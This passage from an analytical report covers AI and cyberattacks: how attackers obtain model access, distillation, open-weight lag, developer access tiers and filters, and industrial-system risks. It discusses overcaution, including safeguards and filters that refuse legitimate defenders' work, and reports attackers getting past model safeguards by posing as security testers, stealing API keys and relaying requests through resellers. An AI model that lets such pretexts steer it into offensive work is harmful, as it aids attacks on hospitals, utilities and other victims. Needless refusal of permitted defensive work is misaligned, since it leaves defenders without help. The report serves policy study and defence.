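To find out whether attacks have become more harmful, researchers would need to follow the same large group of organisations for several years, including those that nobody attacked. They would record how many attacks succeeded and, for each one, the money and working days lost and any delays to hospital treatment. Insurers' claims records already contain some of this information, but many small organisations have no cyber insurance, and those that do may not claim for small losses.

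Researchers would also need to know what caused any change. Investigators would have to record what AI did in each attack, using the same definitions, and their records would have to cover defences too. If AI made attackers twice as productive and defenders twice as good at stopping them, losses might not change even though AI had affected both sides. Researchers could, for example, compare organisations that install fixes quickly with similar ones that install them slowly. If AI is helping attackers exploit known flaws, losses should rise most among the slow ones.

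CSIS wants the US government to work with companies on a national system for tracking breaches. It would help defenders recognise similar attacks and decide which flaws to fix first. If the system also recorded losses and the use of AI, it could supply much of the missing data, as long as victims who now keep quiet were willing or required to report.

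## How attackers get access to capable models

Most of the attackers in the case reports used models that anyone can buy access to. How they got access determines how much a model will do for them and whether its developer can detect them and cut them off.

### Accounts opened under false pretences

The simplest method is to open an account and lie about the purpose. The lie is often plausible because honest security testers ask many of the same questions as attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, deceived Claude into treating its attacks as defensive testing. Google found that APT31, another group based in China, had posed as a security researcher while using Gemini to plan tests against American targets. Google later reported that a group it calls UNC2814 had used a similar pretence.

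These attackers get the same model as any other customer, with its safeguards on. UNC795, also based in China, used Gemini several days a week for research and help with its code, but Gemini didn't comply when the group asked for prohibited tools. The developer also has a record of what the attacker did and can close the account. The attacker can then open another, though this is harder if the developer checks identities.

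Few criminals seem able to build their own models instead of using commercial ones. Xanthorox, a criminal service, was advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini. Its customers were paying a middleman for models they could have bought directly, and Google could disable the accounts behind the service.

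### Stolen keys and dishonest resellers

Attackers can also use someone else's account. A company that builds software on a model connects to it with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the provider bills the key's owner. Customers sometimes leave keys in published code or apps, where thieves find them.

Anthropic points out that a stolen key has resale value, lets an attacker work at the owner's expense and makes the attack look like the owner's activity. One key that ShinyHunters affiliates stole stayed in use for about three weeks, and the activist GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month. An agent can attack many targets in that time; Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

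Prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled on criminal marketplaces in 2026, according to Google, as cited in Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Google sees growing demand, but supply may also have fallen if developers now close stolen accounts faster. Either way, buyers don't seem to regard free open-weight models as a full substitute. Many buyers may not be attackers, since people also buy such accounts in countries where American companies don't sell their models.

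Attackers steal access to AI services along with other credentials. CyberInsider reports that Google discovered a dashboard of more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services. Morris describes another case in which an intruder set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account, then looked for more capacity.

Fraudulent resellers buy stolen API keys and pass their customers' requests through them, switching to a new key when the old one stops working. One relay account that Anthropic examined served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Sharing an account among this many people makes it much harder for a developer to work out what any one of them is doing. Anthropic could identify the students in GTG-10007 partly because it could follow their work over time.

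Customers, including criminals, can't be sure which model a reseller is selling them. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

A stolen API key gives the thief access only to the models its owner can use. A key from an ordinary software company doesn't give access to Mythos 5, so security firms, testing companies and other approved users are more valuable targets.

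### GTG-50020's search for an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies before it began targeting the AI industry. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of the earlier victims and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The attacker tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, including working keys for several companies' models. It used these keys to keep attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar methods. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded.

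The actor said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen methods, and all failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from customers and that the actor never got into Anthropic's systems.

It was therefore much easier for this actor to steal ordinary AI access than to reach an unreleased model. But Anthropic is describing its own defences, and it could report only attempts it noticed. An intelligence service might be more patient or recruit an employee.

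### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A laboratory sends a strong "teacher" model many tasks, records the answers and trains its own "student" model on them. Many developers legitimately do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a laboratory does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

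Few criminals could train a competitive model this way. But if a laboratory does it and publishes the student model's weights, criminals can download them.

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated as if the activity was spread over the whole period.

| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
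|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors. MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, and Anthropic thinks the service was meant to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

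US agencies issued a joint advisory on the subject the same month. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but its report includes no replies from the accused companies, which are also its competitors. Google's experience makes the general pattern more credible. In February it described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, and Morris reports that some later campaigns exceeded 100 million. Google's attackers included companies and researchers from around the world, so the practice isn't limited to China.

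Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model trained on copied exchanges can gain dangerous cyber abilities even if those exchanges contain little about hacking, because general reasoning helps with almost any task. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Zhipu also targeted cyber skills directly. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers made hacking puzzles from public vulnerability data and collected solutions from another American company's best model. Anthropic says they had first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because its cyber safeguards degraded the results.

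GLM-5.3 then became the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. We can't tell how much the copying contributed, since Zhipu could have improved the model in many other ways. Anthropic saw no attempt to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. But Fable 5, which is public, shares Mythos 5's underlying model, so its safeguards also have to keep competitors from copying Mythos 5.

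Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days, while its customers thought they were using Kimi. So an investigator who finds that an attacker used DeepSeek's online service can't be certain which model produced the responses.

### Why open weights come without most safeguards

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. These safeguards don't cover copies that other people run once the developer has released the model's weights (its trained parameters). The copies do keep the model's trained refusals, but further training can remove them. The developer also can't recall the copies, which is why Zhang thinks testing before release is especially important for open-weight models.

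In official tests, two models had few safeguards that attackers would need to remove. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals barely hindered the testing. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though more of them would fail.

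These are the developers' advertised prices for using the models online, but running a large model privately is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A government or a rich gang could pay for the hardware. A lone criminal would probably rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor its customers but may not do so.

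Attackers already use models from companies that publish their weights, as Vapor Panda did with DeepSeek, but it is hard to know how many run them privately.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In cyber ranges, which AISI gives less weight in this comparison, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

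AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3 together. Their tests included ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model receives a known flaw and earns credit for progress towards a working exploit, up to running arbitrary code on the target. Most of the results below are from CAISI (2026), but the average overall score for the leading American models is from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

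| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the closed models. It scored zero out of 41, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so luck can't explain the difference from 20 out of 41. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. K3 was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one set, but K3 had no verified solutions in a harder set.

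K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. This means an open-weight model could sometimes carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could.

The gap may also be smaller for attackers than these scores suggest, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards. An attacker can use all of K3's capabilities, while a better model accessed through an ordinary account may refuse to help when its help would be most useful. It would be better to compare an open-weight model without safeguards to a closed model with them, but the official tests didn't do that.

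K3's weakness quickly became outdated. Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro performed about as well on new, better-protected ranges as Anthropic's restricted model from June.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a range called Doing Life, the Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences don't show that K3.1 Pro is better. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The ranges had no active defenders, and neither model completed Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's two Astra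 models had solved.

AISI concludes that the lag of open-weight models in cyber skills has stayed about the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at the upper end of AISI's range, based on Epoch AI's index and GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in general ability since January 2026, so open-weight developers may find cyber skills harder to match than other skills.

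### How a lag makes a restricted ability public

With a constant lag, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones, but later, so they keep getting more dangerous. If the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. That ratio stays the same as both handle longer tasks.

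The lag also suggests roughly when a restricted ability will become public. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, according to Martin. A developer can keep its own model restricted for longer, but attackers will then be able to use an equally capable open-weight model instead.

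Defenders have to find and fix flaws before an equally capable open-weight model is released. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw 30 days after its launch, and the software's maintainers take another 90 days to fix it. A typical organisation then takes 43 days to install the fix, the median Verizon found for flaws attackers were already exploiting, which brings the total to 163 days. If the open-weight model follows the restricted one by five months, or about 153 days, it arrives ten days before the fix is installed. If the lag is seven months, defenders have about seven weeks to spare.

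This is why a two-month difference in the estimated lag matters so much. The date is only a forecast, because a laboratory could make a sudden advance or decide not to publish its weights. Defenders also get the full head start only if they have the restricted model from the first day, and a small hospital supplier that never gets access has none.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models can help defenders who have little money or no approval to use a restricted model. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. A water company could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and check its network without sending details of its weaknesses to anyone else.

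Defenders may also need a model that won't refuse in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

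Researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model directly, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. They can also repeat one another's experiments on an unchanged model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time.

Dependence on a few companies is a risk for countries too. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one protection, since nobody can switch off a copy that a country already holds. They add that this protection is more vulnerable to politics than people assume. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and a country that relies on them still depends on foreign companies for newer versions.

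The security argument is less certain than the argument about dependence. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to cover every weakness, and that early expert polling suggests attackers may have a short-term advantage. Wider access also helps defenders only if they have time to use it.

A new open-weight model gives attackers little if it only equals models that are already public, and its benefits may easily outweigh the added risk. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of attack ability, as K3.1 Pro did, gives them much more. It probably also helps some defenders with little money, but many of them will still be installing fixes when the first attackers start using it.

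### Theft of a closed model's weights

An attacker who stole the weights of a restricted model would have its full abilities without the developer's monitoring, and wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight model to match it. There seems to be no public case of this happening to a leading closed model. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-sponsored groups it tracked in 2025.

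Thieves have taken less prominent models. Morris reports that Google's incident responders investigated the theft of a healthcare organisation's own model and drug research. They also investigated the theft of internal AI material from a media company, which the thieves then tried to extort. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week of the model's announcement. This was a breach of restricted access rather than a break-in at Meta, but the result was much the same because Meta couldn't get the copies back.

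The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that leading developers' weights are safe. An intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. The size of the files offers some protection because a large transfer is easier to notice. But ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and a state's hackers could spread the transfer over months to avoid detection.

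## How developers restrict access, and whether it works

Developers can't control copies of a model whose weights are public or stolen, but they can restrict the models they run on their own servers. They can limit a model to chosen partners, verify people who want its full cyber abilities, or sell it to everyone and block harmful use. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its strongest model. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling versions of their best models to the public and mainly restricting what those versions would do.

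### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies and non-profits so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Willison (2026), a software developer, summarised Anthropic's aim that day as giving the industry time to prepare.

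Anthropic decided who could join with input from others, including the US government. That spring the White House urged it not to widen access, on national security grounds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Axios. In June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields that had previously had few members, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

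In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest fixes, but they had no direct access to the model and could not ask it for an exploit. Security companies could apply to build it into their products on similar terms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can direct a model freely.

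On 6 October Anthropic announced that members of Glasswing, a hand-picked partnership, would move into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications.

### Verified defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer more cyber ability to people who pass stricter checks.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
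| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, including writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits |

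Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, and most members must let Anthropic keep records of their use.

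Some rules address stolen access. Defense Access members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the stolen key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks would have expired much sooner. But at Vapor Panda's pace, an attacker could still target about 130 organisations in a week.

OpenAI set out from the start to admit more people than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, with Anthropic's, which began with about 40 organisations. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a more permissive model for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI, its rules in June barred members from using their access to serve customers, but by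 August it was letting companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and compared them on a set of requests for advanced security work. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests, Sol with Blue access with 2.0%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, with 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference on these requests because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it. A defender approved for Blue may therefore still be unable to get help with the most sensitive work.

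OpenAI released a stronger specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

Google is a Glasswing partner and also offers Mythos models to approved customers through its cloud service. Its threat reports describe how it trains its own Gemini models to refuse requests and closes accounts, as with UNC795 and Xanthorox. Google has also searched for flaws itself, and its Big Sleep agent had found about 20 zero-days in open-source software by the summer of 2025, according to Meserole. When Google reports such flaws to the maintainers, users can benefit without anyone outside the company having access to the agent.

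### Filters, bans and false alarms

On a public model, the developer has to use refusals, filters and bans to separate attackers from millions of other customers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to overcome its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters can then stop some of the requests that the model does not refuse. If they caught 90% of the remaining 8.5%, only 0.85% of all requests would succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail on different requests, but a request that misleads the model may also mislead the filter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

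Developers usually ban attackers only after they have done something suspicious. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic stopped it. Guru and colleagues describe newer filters that immediately block some activity, such as developing ransomware. They say Anthropic uses its verification scheme to handle riskier work that defenders also do.

Verification is useful partly because even an accurate filter blocks many honest requests. Suppose one in every 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 malicious ones and 19,980 honest ones, so more than 95% of the blocked requests are honest. If most security professionals have verified accounts, the developer can make the public filter stricter without blocking as many professionals.

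Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted that their restrictions would hinder some legitimate work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn of Anthropic said the company was being deliberately conservative with Claude Fable 5, which meant passing some legitimate security work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Astra's safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

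These restrictions apply to customers, and a developer can turn them off for its own tests. OpenAI had turned them off when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack.

### Detected and undetected misuse

The main evidence that restriction works is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable or Mythos models through August 2026.

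Two failed attempts are stronger evidence than this absence, because someone is known to have tried. GTG-50020 never got access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted, and Zhipu gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking solutions because of the model's safeguards. But both accounts come from Anthropic, and Zhipu turned to another American company's model instead.

The absence of detected attacks is weaker evidence. By the end of August, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time. Anthropic may also have missed some attacks. If attackers ran five operations on these models and Anthropic had an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, it would miss all five about a third of the time. With a 50% chance of noticing each, it would miss them all only 3% of the time. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

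OpenAI's testing before the release of GPT-5.6 found general ways to overcome the model's safeguards. The company says it has since improved the safeguards.

On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for the general release of a model with Mythos-level abilities. The statement is easier to reconcile with the release if the safeguards lacked precision, not strength. Anthropic wanted both, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked a lot of legitimate work. But outsiders had little time to test whether they were strong enough.

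### The shrinking head start

Anthropic expected defenders to have a six-to-eighteen-month head start before other companies matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which performed almost as well in AISI's tests, 16 days after Mythos Preview.

However, the public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave a more permissive version only to vetted defenders. How long the head start lasts therefore depends on whether the later model has safeguards.

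| Later model | Who could use it | Time after Mythos Preview's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Paying customers, with safeguards | 16 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone who could run the weights, without the developer's control | About 7 months |

A competitor caught up much sooner than Anthropic expected. But Anthropic roughly predicted when attackers could get a similar model that no developer controlled, at least if K3.1 Pro's results on simulated networks are a good guide. Defenders had about seven months to prepare if safeguards on public models mostly work, but little more than two weeks if attackers can easily overcome them.

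### The dispute over restricted access

Supporters argue that restricting access gives defenders more time. Meserole says that giving defenders advanced abilities first is one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Critics can reply that maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws AI has found, and that some of this work didn't require a restricted model. CyberScoop reports that an Anthropic security product based on the public Opus 4.8 had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The restricted model probably gave defenders more time, but we can't tell how many fixes would have happened without it.

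Both sides agree that the delay will be short. In its strategy for cyber defence, CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to have similar models within a year, if it doesn't already, and urges organisations to strengthen their defences within months. Critics conclude that a brief delay is a poor reason to keep good tools from defenders. Supporters answer that a delay helps even slow organisations. Suppose a company needs a year to fix a flaw that a restricted model has found. If attackers get an equal model after seven months, the company is exposed to them for five months, instead of the twelve it would face if they had the model from the start. This argument works only for companies that learn about the flaw at the beginning.

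In June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools. Organisations without access can still benefit, as hospitals do when Microsoft fixes a flaw in software they use. A small utility can also now apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. But a water company gains little from the fixes or the access if it has nobody to install the fixes or run the model. CSIS recommends public money for local utilities and small businesses, which would address this problem more directly than wider access.

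Another complaint is that developers decide who gets access. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and points out that selective access also lets developers make money from abilities they consider dangerous. A security company without access may lose customers to one that has it. Someone has to make that decision while access is limited, but it doesn't have to be a company selling the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

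Foreign governments have a stronger complaint. Organisations from more than 15 countries have been given access, but one government can remove them all within days. Supporters of restriction argue that the United States has good reason to keep dangerous models from its rivals, and that every new user is another possible source of leaks. But the American licence requirement in June also cut off allies, who run much of the same software and face many of the same attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access.

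Access restrictions also hinder honest researchers. Many defenders complained that leading models refused their requests too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Under Anthropic's scheme, an independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, among other conditions. Anthropic points out that anyone can still use its public models to review code, find flaws in their own software and fix known problems. The restrictions therefore mainly affect people whose work most resembles an attack, and developers have the most reason to check those people.

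Critics can also argue that the checks may miss the people they are meant to stop. An identity document doesn't show what somebody intends to do. One of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company and might have looked like a promising applicant. A fraudulent North Korean employee could get access through an honest employer. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers, but these may miss a well-made false identity. Supporters can reply that even imperfect verification makes it harder for a banned user to return and gives investigators a name to start with.

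### A record that could settle it

Much of this dispute is about facts that developers could record. For each model, they could publish how many people had each level of access, how many attempts at misuse they detected, how far each attempt got, and which attacks they learned about only later from others.

Developers would also have to measure how often they miss an attack. A developer could hire outside testers to carry out harmless imitation attacks without warning the staff who look for misuse. Finding no real attacks would be reassuring if the staff noticed 45 of 50 imitations, but would mean very little if they noticed only five.

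Incident responders could provide a second estimate. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for attacks:

estimated total = attacks the developer found × attacks responders found ÷ attacks both found

Suppose a developer finds 20 attacks that used its model, responders find 10, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 50. Together they know of 26, so about 24 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because careful attackers are likely to evade both the developer and the responders. Responders would also have to know which model an attacker used, and they often can't tell from a victim's network.

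To find out whether the head start helped, researchers would need to know when maintainers fixed each flaw that a restricted model found, when users installed the fix, and when attackers first exploited the flaw. Supporters of restricted access would have a strong case if most users had installed the fixes before the first attacks, and if fewer had done so for flaws that only public models found. Critics would have the stronger case if attackers with open-weight models usually exploited the flaws before users installed the fixes, or if developers' records showed that they had refused many requests from people who later passed verification and few from people who turned out to be attackers.

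## Evidence about critical infrastructure

Developers restrict access to their models to give defenders time to install fixes, but a waterworks or power station may have to wait months to install them. These facilities are part of critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would endanger or disrupt a society. They depend on operational technology (OT), which runs their physical equipment. Most evidence about AI and hacking comes from office networks, so it only partly applies to OT.

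### How operational technology differs from office systems

A typical OT device is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves or motors. Companies replace office laptops every few years but often keep a PLC for decades. Many PLCs still in use were designed before anyone expected to connect them to the internet, and some manufacturers no longer make fixes for them.

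Installing a fix is also riskier at an industrial site than in an office, where staff can restart their laptops overnight. A water treatment plant runs day and night, so its engineers have to stop part of the process or test the fix on spare equipment, which a small plant may not own. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) states that in industrial operations "every change poses a threat of errors". An engineer may therefore be right to leave a known flaw unfixed until the next planned shutdown.

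A failed attack could also interrupt a service by making old equipment fail. Sabin (2026) explains in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands.

Industrial plants have protections that offices lack. Separate safety systems shut equipment down when pressure, temperature or another reading leaves a safe range, and staff can often work valves and switches by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment manually. But safety systems can also be attacked. In 2017, hackers tampered with the one at a Saudi petrochemical plant, although the plant shut down without an explosion.

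Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

Critical infrastructure has also been protected by how little most attackers know about industrial equipment. An attacker who reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC) has to understand both the device and the process it controls to predict whether changing a value will do nothing, trigger a safety shutdown or slowly ruin a pump. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort required often discouraged hackers from trying. A security specialist says in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers used to have to obtain the equipment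 or study its manuals, and that a model can shorten that work.

Kaspersky, a security company, also worries that industrial firms are asking public models for help with their OT problems, and that the knowledge that builds up there will eventually help attackers (Help Net Security, *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, 2026). This is speculative, since it depends on whether developers train their models on these conversations. Published manuals are a more obvious source of such knowledge.

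Attackers need much less knowledge to interrupt a service than to destroy equipment. SANS found that defenders often concentrated on protecting controllers when the weak point was the systems operators use to monitor and manage the process. If those systems fail, operations suffer regardless of which computers the malware is on. Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping fuel in 2021 after an attack on its office computers.

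### Tests on simulated and planned attacks

The later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range was small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would translate to real, defended systems.

In a working plant, a failed attempt could alert the control room or stop the plant by accident. A saboteur might be satisfied with an accidental shutdown, but it would be a failure for a spy who wanted to stay hidden for years.

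The security company Frenos tested more models on a narrower task. It gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to put together the steps needed to reach particular goals. Frenos published the study in October 2026 without naming the models, and Sabin reports the results.

| Models in the Frenos study | Attempts that produced a complete attack plan |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
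| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The study included 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan. If Frenos divided these equally, each model made about 252, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between 90% and 36%. More surprisingly, three frontier models did worse than an open-weight one. Perhaps they refused some requests, in which case their scores would reflect their safeguards more than their ability. Outsiders can't check this without the models' names.

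However, the models only had to plan an attack. They didn't have to collect the information about the target, get into its network or cope with a valve that didn't behave as the manual described. Human planners also make mistakes about such things, and find out only when they try. Frenos also sells security testing for industrial systems, so it benefits if operators find the results frightening.

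Still, the scores may understate what the models could do. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple scaffold and that a better one could have helped. The figure for open-weight models may also be out of date, because after the study came out, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's ranges.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in an earlier test on real types of industrial equipment, Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities and other industries use. This makes it more plausible that a model's help would apply to actual devices, but a test on a device outside a plant can't show how an attack would affect the water supply.

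### A water utility in Monterrey

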